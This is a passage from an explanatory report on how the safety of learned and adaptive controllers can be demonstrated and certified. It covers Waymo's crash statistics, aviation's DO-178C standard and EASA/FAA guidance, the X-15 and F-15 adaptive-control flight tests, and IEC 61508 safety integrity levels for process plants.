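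By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers in the same areas. The company leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human figure for unreported injury crashes. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
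|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row corresponds to about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The last row has far fewer events, about three crashes against an expected 58, but the 95% upper bound for three observed events is 7.8, still 87% below 58.

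These are the company's own calculations, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, supports them. The study, described in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and included only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

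The choice of baseline matters here, as it did with poorly tuned PID loops. Waymo's human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right baseline for measuring how the cars change road safety today, but a comparison with sober professional drivers would be more demanding. Miller (2026) disputes a claim by the group Impact NYC that Waymo has a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire drivers. Waymo says that no public data support a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

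*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes another caution from Bryan Reimer of MIT, that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles come from cars that differ from today's. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total, and that dividing the record by software version would leave too little data on each version. Both points are reasonable. The pooled figures are good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and releasing software has reduced injuries, but weaker evidence about any particular release.

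### What they leave open about deaths

Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that threshold assumes no deaths. Humanoid Liability, an incident-tracking site, lists a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved an empty Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes another fatal crash that September, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was thrown into the path of another car. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026, after the period that Waymo analysed, when a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. These accounts don't establish the total number of deaths. In the two crashes they describe in detail, the Waymo did not cause the first collision, but a rate that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include them.

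Each fatal crash raises the distance needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles:

| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound on the rate, for n miles | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 711 million |

If the count to June 2026 is two, the observed rate is 0.7 per 100 million miles, below the national figure. The upper bound is 2.3, about twice the national figure, so the data are compatible with Waymo being either safer or more dangerous than the average driver in this respect. The national figure is also a rough benchmark, because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes and includes the freeways and country roads that are missing from Waymo's analysis. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically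 significant result.

Zipper (2026) is sceptical in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, while The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* cites a serious-injury rate about a tenth that of human drivers. The evidence supports The Argument on injuries on city streets, but we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer when only deaths are counted.

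The injury results are still evidence about deaths. If driverless cars had the same mix of minor and severe crashes as human drivers, 82% fewer injury crashes would mean roughly 82% fewer fatal ones. Serious injuries fell even more, which suggests that a smaller share of the crashes are severe. But driverless cars may have rare failures that people seldom have. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. When Waymo did make mistakes, it had usually been too cautious. In one case, a car that was not qualified for freeways took a wrong route onto one and stopped in a live lane. Another driver swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

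A shared fault could also affect many cars at once. In April 2026, the Chinese operator Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes appear to have followed. The rule of three treats each mile as a separate trial, but miles driven by cars running the same software are not separate trials of a fault that affects all of them on the same day.

Evidence on deaths now takes less time to gather. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, which would cut his estimate to about two years. A car fleet can gather this evidence in service within a few years, but aviation still cannot gather enough to show that it meets its target.

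### Prior evidence, simulation and near misses

Engineers have proposed several ways to reduce the hours of testing required, including counting what they already know. In a simple Bayesian version, the assessor treats prior evidence as equivalent to m failure-free hours, and n failure-free hours of testing then give an upper bound of 3/(m + n) on the failure rate. For a car, good results on injuries and a sound design could reasonably justify an m large enough to reduce testing substantially. To meet aviation's target, an assessor with a million hours of testing would need prior evidence worth 2,999 million hours, so the bound would depend almost entirely on the choice of m. A manufacturer and a sceptical regulator could choose very different values, and a million hours of testing would do little to narrow their disagreement. New learned controllers also have few predecessors with service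 records long enough to justify a large m.

Simulation and accelerated testing save time by skipping the uneventful hours. Suppose dangerous situations arise once every 100,000 hours and the target is one failure in a billion hours. To meet it, the controller must fail in no more than one in 10,000 of these situations. By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated situations without a failure would show this, instead of 3 billion ordinary hours.

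The saving depends on having a complete list of dangers and knowing how often each kind arises. It also depends on the simulator's accuracy, as the drone with unmodelled motor delays showed. Waymo used the method when it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the cars avoid many deadly human mistakes. But testing on crashes that people caused cannot reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make, such as stopping on a freeway because it has reached the edge of its permitted area.

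Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide data sooner. In November 2026 three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. There were no injuries or collisions, but the state had enough evidence to suspend the company's freeway service. A low count of near misses is less informative, because an assessor can't convert it into an accident rate without knowing how many near misses occur for each accident. A ratio taken from human drivers may not fit a machine that makes different mistakes. Developers may also train a controller to avoid whatever the assessor counts, without making the worst accidents rarer.

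Process plants can use near misses with more confidence because they can count the demands on an independent shutdown system. Directly confirming the rate of one accident in 10,000 years in Beale and Dunford's example would take 30,000 accident-free years. The example assumes that demands come no more than once in ten years, and showing that takes only 30 years without a demand, or three years on ten similar units. Engineers can test the protective systems separately. However, the ten units must run the same controller under similar conditions. If each has a network trained on its own data, engineers cannot simply add their years together.

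## Certification in aviation: tracing behaviour to requirements

No practical amount of testing can show that flight software meets the billion-hour target, so aviation authorities examine how its developer specified, wrote and checked it. For aircraft, premise 3 (that developers can show safety in a form the approver accepts) depends on whether developers can produce the records this examination needs for a learned controller. The main rulebook is DO-178C, written by an international committee. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, both the FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accept it as the definitive way to show that airborne software complies with the law.

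### From hazard to test under DO-178C

Engineers start by listing the aircraft's functions, working out what would happen if each one failed or worked incorrectly, and assigning the result to one of five hazard classes. The class determines the design assurance level (DAL), which sets how many objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
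|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| Major: much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor: slightly heavier workload | D | 26 | No requirement |
| No effect on safety | E | 0 | No requirement |

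Take an invented example, the motor that trims an aircraft's tail. The requirement is that the motor must stop if the pilot presses a disconnect button, or if it runs too fast while the flaps are up. A runaway motor could crash the aircraft, so the software is DAL A. The developer first breaks the requirement into low-level requirements that a programmer can work from, such as the exact speed that counts as too fast. The programmer then writes a line of code:

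if disconnect or (fast and flaps_up) then stop the motor

The developer records which requirement each line of code implements. This link, called traceability, has to work in both directions, so every requirement must lead to code and every line must lead back to a requirement.

Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. This measure is called structural coverage. For DAL C, a single test in which the motor stops would cover the line. DAL B also needs a test in which it keeps running. For DAL A, testers must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests:

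| Test | Disconnect pressed | Too fast | Flaps up | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | stops |
| 2 | no | no | yes | runs |
| 3 | no | yes | no | runs |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | stops |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in speed, tests 1 and 3 only in the flaps, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. Structural coverage is mainly a way to find behaviour that no requirement asked for. If the programmer had left in a few lines from an older aircraft, for example, the requirements wouldn't mention them, so the tests would probably never run them and they would show up as a gap in coverage.

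### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A neural network could do the trim motor's job too. Its program would be a few short loops that multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. That code is easy to review, and every test runs all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can give 100% coverage, because each input exercises every neuron to some degree. Full coverage therefore doesn't show how good the tests were. A coverage gap could not expose unwanted behaviour, because that behaviour would be in the weights.

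Traceability fails at the low-level requirements. The top-level requirement for the motor still exists, but nobody writes the low-level requirements that would explain each weight, because training sets the weights. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation, identifies this as a gap in the current approach. A machine produces a network's detailed design, which engineers would conventionally write for other people to read and audit.

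Conventional controllers also contain numbers, such as the table of gains in a gain-scheduled autopilot. But each set of gains applies to a stated flight condition, and an engineer can recalculate how stable the aircraft is with those gains. A single weight in a neural network, by contrast, may affect the output in every flight condition.

The break in traceability is less serious for control than for vision. Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a runway in a photograph, so the training images have to serve as part of the requirement. A control engineer can state how far the aircraft may overshoot a target altitude or how many g it may pull, and test a network against those limits. It is difficult to show that the network also keeps the aircraft within them between the tested conditions.

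Another common objection, that AI software is non-deterministic, is wrong for frozen networks. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI software as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". A frozen network running on the same hardware gives the same output each time it receives the same input, so a tester can repeat any test and get the same result. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable.

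### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) explains that civil certification assumes developers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. A controller that learns online changes its parameters in flight, so the earlier verification may no longer apply.

Engineers tried such controllers long before neural networks were practical. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, at up to Mach 6.7 and 350,000 feet. Its control surfaces had very different effects in thin and thick air. Two of the three aircraft used fixed gains. The third, the X-15-3, had a Honeywell controller called the MH-96 that kept its gains as high as it could without making the aircraft oscillate. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the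 NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct its rule as

y = |G(s) · δ| − k

Here δ is the controller's output, and G(s) is a filter that passes only oscillations near half a cycle per second, where instability tended to appear. The threshold k separates acceptable from unacceptable oscillation. The controller lowered its gain when y was positive and raised it when y was negative. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as good as or better than the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry, and its engineers did not need to prepare a table of gains.

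On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the X-15-3's controls as it climbed through 85,000 feet. The aircraft drifted off its heading and was pointing 15 degrees to the right at its peak of 266,000 feet. It then entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was left in an upside-down dive. The MH-96, the aircraft's adaptive flight control system, then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that prevented him from pulling out. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

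Investigators disagree about how much of the accident to blame on the controller. Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, assuming that the disturbance had reduced the right-hand control surface's effectiveness by 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and went into a limit cycle, much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a mathematical proof of stability, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same failure. They argue that the crash exposed the MH-96's lack of such a proof, and that with today's methods all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have been safe.

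That claim goes beyond the evidence. The 80% loss is an assumed effect of the disturbance, and the simulation failed to reproduce some events, including the pilot's recovery from the spin. The comparison also left out the fixed-gain controller from the other two aircraft. If that controller would also have lost control, the adaptation was not the decisive fault. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) were more careful in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, writing that the interplay between controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

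NASA's review of the X-15 accident blames a wider set of failures. According to NASA (2015), designers had added a wing-mounted experiment whose motor caused no trouble at lower altitudes but produced electrical arcs in thinner air, which disturbed the flight-critical systems. An important cockpit instrument did not show which mode it was in, and ground controllers did not tell the pilot about faults they could see. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) concludes that these failures substantially affected the pilot's decisions before he lost control.

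In both accounts, the limit cycle blocked the recovery, but NASA traces the start of the accident to the electrical fault. The accident is therefore weak evidence against adaptive control in general. It is stronger evidence that certifiers should examine what a controller does after other equipment has failed, because engineers had considered the limit cycle harmless on its own. Jeb Orr, who worked on the NASA review, says that a classical mathematical method explains the oscillation, and that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

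NASA continued to pursue adaptive control. For its Space Launch System rocket, it chose a fixed-gain controller with an adaptive addition that raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its path and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. The agency tested it in 2013 by flying an F/A-18 fighter through more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. The designers kept the adaptive rule simple so they could still relate it to the usual measures of stability.

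### NASA's learning network on an F-15

NASA tested a system closer to today's learned controllers in a modified F-15 fighter. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes 2006 tests in which an onboard neural network learned in real time while the flight-control system injected failures. The goal was to help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft.

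Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe how it worked. A model of the aircraft converted the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces, and a PID rule corrected the errors. The network looked for patterns in those errors and added a correction of its own. In simplified form:

correction = Wᵀ · B

dW/dt = −G · (Z · B + L · |Z| · W)

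B contains combinations of sensor readings and commands, and W contains the network's weights. Z measures how far the aircraft is from the desired motion, and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weights back towards zero to limit their growth. When there is no error, Z is zero and the weights stop changing.

The engineers could inject two types of failure. They could lock the left half of the horizontal tail at its normal position or up to four degrees from it. They could also multiply the gain of the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, by factors between −0.5 and 0.8, which could make the aircraft less stable.

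A mathematical proof guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights would stay within bounds, but it did not cover a computer fault. The network ran on a single processor with no duplicate, so a fault could push a control surface rapidly to its limit. In a simulation of such a fault, the pilot asked for no more than a 2 g change from steady flight. The original safety monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

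The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which placed a moving window around the network's command. Inside the window the command could change as fast as the machinery allowed, but the window could only drift slowly. If the command reached an edge, the limiter held it there and stopped the network from learning. If this lasted longer than a fraction of a second, the limiter disconnected the network. In the same simulated fault, the peak fell to about 2.3 g.

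This protection had a drawback that matters for certification. The engineers set the permitted drift separately for each axis, type of failure and size of failure, which they could do because they had chosen the failures themselves. Engineers would not have that information about unexpected damage to an airliner, and coping with such damage is the main reason to want an online-learning controller. In some simulations of severe failures, the limiter also disconnected the network almost as soon as it was switched on.

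Larson and colleagues compare a flight with a locked tail surface to a simulation of it, and the two agree closely, which is good evidence that the simulator is accurate. They do not measure whether the aircraft flew better with the network than with its conventional controller, so their results do not support premise 1. In a piloted simulator test with no failures, four of the network's yaw weights kept growing throughout. They remained small and caused only slight disturbances, but a certifier would want to know how large they might become on a ten-hour flight.

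### What adaptive controllers cannot easily document

Jacklin went through 25 items that DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, required developers to provide. He judged that 19 of them, including source code, test results and even the traceability document, were no harder to provide for adaptive controllers than for ordinary ones. The learning code is ordinary code, and developers can trace it to ordinary requirements. The other six items concern what the controller should do and how to check it.

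| Item | Why it is harder for an adaptive controller |
|---|---|
| Performance requirements | The usual measures of stability assume fixed gains |
| Software requirements | Developers know only roughly what successful adaptation looks like |
| Verification plan | No accepted procedure shows that learning reaches the right answer fast enough |
| Test cases | Several sets of weights may be correct, or none |
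| Life-cycle data | Engineers tune by trial and error and often fail to record what did not work |
| Certification plan | No approved example exists to copy |

Brute-force testing is impractical because ten quantities such as speed, weight and damage, each with five possible values, already give nearly ten million combinations. DO-178B favoured redundancy in which two dissimilar programs compute the same answer and a monitor compares their results. This is difficult with adaptive controllers because two of them may reach the same end state by different routes, and the monitor could not distinguish a legitimate difference from a fault.

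Stability proofs help only in part. The usual method, due to Lyapunov, is to find a quantity that behaves like stored energy, always positive and never increasing. If one exists, disturbances cannot grow without limit. But the proof needs a model of the aircraft, and damage changes the aircraft. It also doesn't guarantee how quickly the controller will adapt, and one that takes ten minutes to learn to fly a damaged aircraft may be too late. Jacklin adds that few engineers understand these proofs well enough to accept them as evidence.

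The small deliberate disturbances that adaptive controllers may need raise another difficulty. Suppose an aircraft's response y depends on its motion x and the control movement u:

y = a · x + b · u

The controller has to learn a and b in the equation y = ax + bu. In steady flight it always sets u = −2x, so the equation becomes y = (a − 2b)x. If the sensors show that y = −x, then a = 1 and b = 1 fit the data, but so do a = 5 and b = 3. If the first pair is correct, the second overstates the power of the control surface threefold, and the recorded flight data can't reveal the mistake. The mistake becomes dangerous only when the controller has to depart from u = −2x, for example after damage.

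A small extra movement of u that does not depend on x breaks the tie. Engineers call the general condition persistent excitation. With φ = (x, u), it requires that over every time window of some length T

∫ φ φᵀ dt ≥ α · I, for some fixed α > 0

The inputs must keep varying in every direction, or some combination of parameters stays unknown. Cruise flight is deliberately steady, so an airliner would have to shake its controls slightly to meet this condition. The alternative is to switch learning off while errors are small. Jacklin notes that this is easy to try in simulation but difficult to verify by analysis.

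Some developers told him that ordinary methods could satisfy every item in DO-178B, even for adaptive software. He agreed that they could write the documents, but the standard does not specify how to judge whether the documents are good enough. The FAA and the engineers it authorises have to decide, and they had no earlier approval to use for comparison. This part of the resistance is circular, because approval requires a precedent that only an earlier approval could set.

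### EASA's W-shaped process

American and European regulators have started with frozen networks, whose behaviour does not change after testing. Because requirements cannot be traced to a network's weights, EASA asks instead for learning assurance. This is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required on new data and under disturbance.

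Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with design going down the left side and testing coming up the right. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For a learned component, the steps run roughly as follows:

1. Engineers give the component its requirements and state its operational design domain, for example the altitudes, weights and temperatures in which it must work.
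2. They write requirements for the data, then collect it, check its accuracy and look for gaps in the domain.
3. They train the model and measure its performance on separate data that played no part in training.
4. They freeze the model, convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not degraded it.
5. They install it in the larger system and test that system against the original requirements.

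Engineers can now trace a requirement to the training data, and the data to a particular version of the model. If the model fails in cold weather, an investigator can check whether the training data included cold weather. But the investigator cannot use these records to determine what the network will do with an input that falls between two of its training examples.

EASA therefore also asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not prescribe a formula. One simple version, from standard statistics, uses n independent test cases and holds with 95% confidence:

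true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 test cases, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points. A network that gets 1% of them wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most 2.2%. Even with no errors in 10,000 cases, the rule of three only excludes rates above three in 10,000. These figures may be good enough for an advisory tool but are far too weak for a network that controls an aircraft's elevator. They also hold only if real flights resemble the test data.

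EASA's 2024 guidance covered AI that assists people or works with them under supervision. The agency said it would at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. It would not accept even these in software at DAL A or B. The limits excluded reinforcement learning, the method behind the Yokkaichi and tokamak controllers, no matter how well a controller performed. A network trained to imitate an existing controller could still qualify in software below DAL B.

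The limits are starting to change. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

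In June 2026 the agency also issued a draft of its next concept paper, the first to give guidance on reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) says the draft also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation ended on 12 August. A concept paper is guidance and does not approve any product.

Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they expected the first formal EASA approvals by the end of that year. EASA states that certification projects already use its concept papers through special conditions, which are one-off requirements for novel features. Yet the agency's September 2026 summary of its AI work, prepared for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, lists guidance, a proposed rule and research but no approved product (EASA, 2026). The approvals are probably late, although a manufacturer could have received one without publicity.

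### The FAA's split and the Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA has written less general guidance and prefers to learn from individual applications. Its roadmap separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI, and the first approvals will cover only learned systems. This split is practical because the agency can approve a numbered version of a frozen model and require a new assessment when the developer changes it. However, freezing a model does not make its behaviour traceable to requirements, so a learned system still needs some other evidence.

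The most detailed example is a tool from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer where Cofer works. It recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced an existing method that needs heavy computation with a compact neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is DAL D.

Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network, its operational design domain, the data collection and training, and the test results. The two sides then agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document it uses to settle new questions case by case. The FAA did not relax its requirements even though the network was only a small part of a larger program. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning methods if the applicant supplies good enough evidence.

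That is true at DAL D, but the case was unusually favourable. At this level, DO-178C does not require structural coverage or a trace from each line of code to a low-level requirement. A neural network undermines both kinds of evidence, but Collins did not have to supply either. The older algorithm could also provide correct answers for comparison. If such a network had five inputs and engineers tried 20 values of each, they could check all 3.2 million combinations by computer. A controller that moves the elevator needs both the coverage and the trace, and the effect of each command depends on what the aircraft does next.

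Moving a function to a lower level is sometimes legitimate. Jacklin suggested that an adaptive controller might qualify for a lower category if the pilot had to switch it on. He cited a Garmin autopilot with a button that can level the wings from 75 degrees of bank. Garmin certified the button as part of the autopilot, a tool for the pilot. This reasoning holds as long as the pilot has time to notice a bad output and override it.

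### A standard still in draft

A shared standard would spare manufacturers from satisfying the FAA and EASA separately. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The August 2025 draft covered only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, up to DAL C, and left out information security and human factors. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026.

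ED-324 missed that date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it among the standards still under development, and the committee's web page describes it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page does not indicate a wider scope for the first edition. A separate study of what reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027, and the committee plans to cover such methods in a second edition.

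Publication will therefore make little immediate difference to flight control. Software that moves an airliner's control surfaces is DAL A, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B. EASA has said it will revisit its limits as methods improve, so learned flight controllers are not permanently ruled out. But a manufacturer that wanted to certify one today would have no agreed list of evidence to collect. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

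### Paperwork or product

Critics can object that all this judges a developer's paperwork and neglects the thing that flies. A careful team could document every dataset and still produce a network with a dangerous flaw, while a careless team might produce a safe one. The FAA partly agrees. It is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model, and wants applicants to set requirements for the model itself and show that it meets them. The cruise-level adviser illustrates the properties the agency has in mind:

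- Precision is how closely the advice matches the correct altitude in the data.
- Behaviour includes what the network does outside its design domain, for example at a weight the aircraft should never have.
- Expected error and level of confidence are statistical estimates of how wrong the advice may be in service and how far to trust it.
- Sensitivity is how much the advice changes with a small change in an input. A 1% error in the aircraft's weight should not move the advice by several thousand feet.
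- Data completeness means that the data cover every valid combination of inputs.

The committee replies that its process does cover the product. Developers must still assess the hazards, set performance requirements for the whole system and meet them, and do more work when a failure would be worse. The limits on scope also keep the least understood methods away from the most dangerous functions. Jacklin questioned whether following every best practice proves that a system is safe, and admitted that conventional software certified under DO-178B might not be safe either.

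The better approach depends on the assurance level. For major failures, the class that leads to DAL C, the usual target is less than one per 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 failure-free hours would support that figure, and a hundred computers each running a simulator at a hundred times real speed would finish in 30 hours. If the simulator is realistic, it is practical to collect direct evidence about the product at this level, and the FAA is right to ask for it. A developer with good results could fairly complain if an approver rejected those results only because the weights have no written requirements.

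The same computers would need 34 years to simulate the 3 billion hours required to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough, and nobody could be sure that the simulator was realistic enough. At DAL A, developers of conventional software make up for the missing test evidence with traceability and structural coverage, but learning assurance does not yet provide equally strong evidence. Refusing to certify a learned flight controller on today's evidence is therefore reasonable. Its developers would have to prove mathematically what the network can do, as researchers have tried with small collision-avoidance networks, or add a conventional backup that can take over.

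## Safety standards for process plants and cars

A chemical plant's owner judges whether its control program is safe enough, under the supervision of a workplace regulator. No authority approves the program the way the FAA approves an autopilot. In the United States, a carmaker also certifies its own cars, while in Europe an authority must approve a new model before the maker can sell it. Premise 3, that developers can show safety in a form the approver accepts, therefore depends on who the approver is and what evidence they require.

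### How a hazard study sets a SIL

Plants rely on two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Manufacturers follow IEC 61508, first published in 1998, when they develop safety equipment, and usually pay an independent company such as TÜV or exida to certify the result. Plant owners and their engineering contractors follow IEC 61511 when they build certified equipment into a shutdown system. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of Norwegian lecture notes, demonstrates the method on a tank that separates gas from liquid.

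The work begins with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Designers, operators and maintenance staff go through the plant section by section, combining quantities such as flow and pressure with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "more pressure", they ask what could raise the pressure in a tank. The control valve on the outlet might close when it shouldn't, which could burst the tank and cause an explosion.

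Suppose the valve would do this once a year, and the company tolerates a burst no more than once in 1,000 years. The protective equipment must then supply this risk reduction factor (RRF):

RRF = frequency without protection ÷ tolerable frequency = 1 ÷ (1/1,000) = 1,000

A mechanical relief valve reduces the risk by a factor of 10. A safety function that measures the pressure and closes the inlet must provide the remaining factor of 100, so it may fail at most once in 100 demands. This limit is the boundary between safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2, and Lundteigen chooses SIL 2, the stricter level. The SIL determines how much redundancy, review and testing the function needs.

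In this calculation, engineers may assume that the ordinary control system stops at most nine out of ten disturbances that begin elsewhere. Assuming a higher fraction means claiming SIL 1 performance, which requires SIL 1 evidence. The control system gets no credit for stopping disturbances it caused itself. These limits apply equally to a PID loop and a neural network, so a learned controller gets no extra credit for holding the pressure unusually steady.

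### Why the shutdown system must be independent

Multiplying the factors assumes independent failures, as it did in the earlier runaway example. ISO 13577, a safety standard for industrial furnaces, therefore requires the sensors in a protective system to be independent of process control. At Buncefield, a single stuck gauge disabled both the level reading and its alarms. A learned controller that shared a pressure sensor with the shutdown system would create the same weakness. If the sensor stuck at a low reading, the controller would keep raising the pressure and the shutdown system would not trip.

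More frequent control errors raise the accident rate and can also change how engineers must assess the safety function. If a learned controller wrongly closed the outlet valve ten times a year, the function would fall into the standard's high-demand class, which covers functions that the plant needs once a year or more. Engineers rate functions in this class by dangerous failures per hour, so they would have to redo the assessment.

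### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508 grades software techniques for each SIL. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, the standard makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Lundteigen explains that "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, and that developers who use it anyway should justify their choice. She also writes that the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI, which is stricter than her definition of "not recommended". The two readings may have much the same effect in practice, because a developer would have to persuade an assessor without any agreed method for doing so.

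The entry is weak evidence about today's learned controllers because it concerns AI used for fault correction and predates practical deep learning. Lundteigen gives better reasons for caution. Two of them, the lack of a specification and the inability to review the code for design faults, are versions of the traceability problem in aviation. She adds that safety software should be simple enough for engineers to verify fully and should behave predictably every time the plant needs it. ABB, which makes safety controllers, bans loops in safety functions written in one of its programming languages, and a neural network's program consists mostly of loops.

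Plant engineers once had a similar argument about software. Until the 1980s, shutdown systems used electrical relays, and many specialists doubted that programmable controllers could replace them. According to Lundteigen, they objected that software was harder to understand and verify, that its faults could stay hidden for years, that people could change it too easily, and that there was no agreed way to develop it. IEC 61508 eventually provided one, and programmable shutdown systems are now normal. This suggests that resistance can end once a standard exists. But engineers made safety software acceptable partly by restricting it until they could review it, and they can't do the same with a large network's weights.

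A service record may also provide evidence. IEC 61508 lets manufacturers use field data to justify simpler hardware, and exida suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices would need 3.4 years to reach that total. The four years at Yokkaichi provide about 0.1% of those hours and cover only one application. Lundteigen also warns that software upgrades can invalidate earlier data.

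### The next edition

Standards bodies are now writing rules for AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes:

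- Class I covers technology that developers can assess with existing safety standards.
- Class II covers technology that existing standards don't fully fit, but for which developers can state the necessary properties and find methods to demonstrate them.
- Class III covers technology for which nobody yet has adequate methods.

A large network is unlikely to be in Class I. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a German review of the draft report, notes that deep-learning systems are too complex to describe fully, which makes them difficult to evaluate fully.

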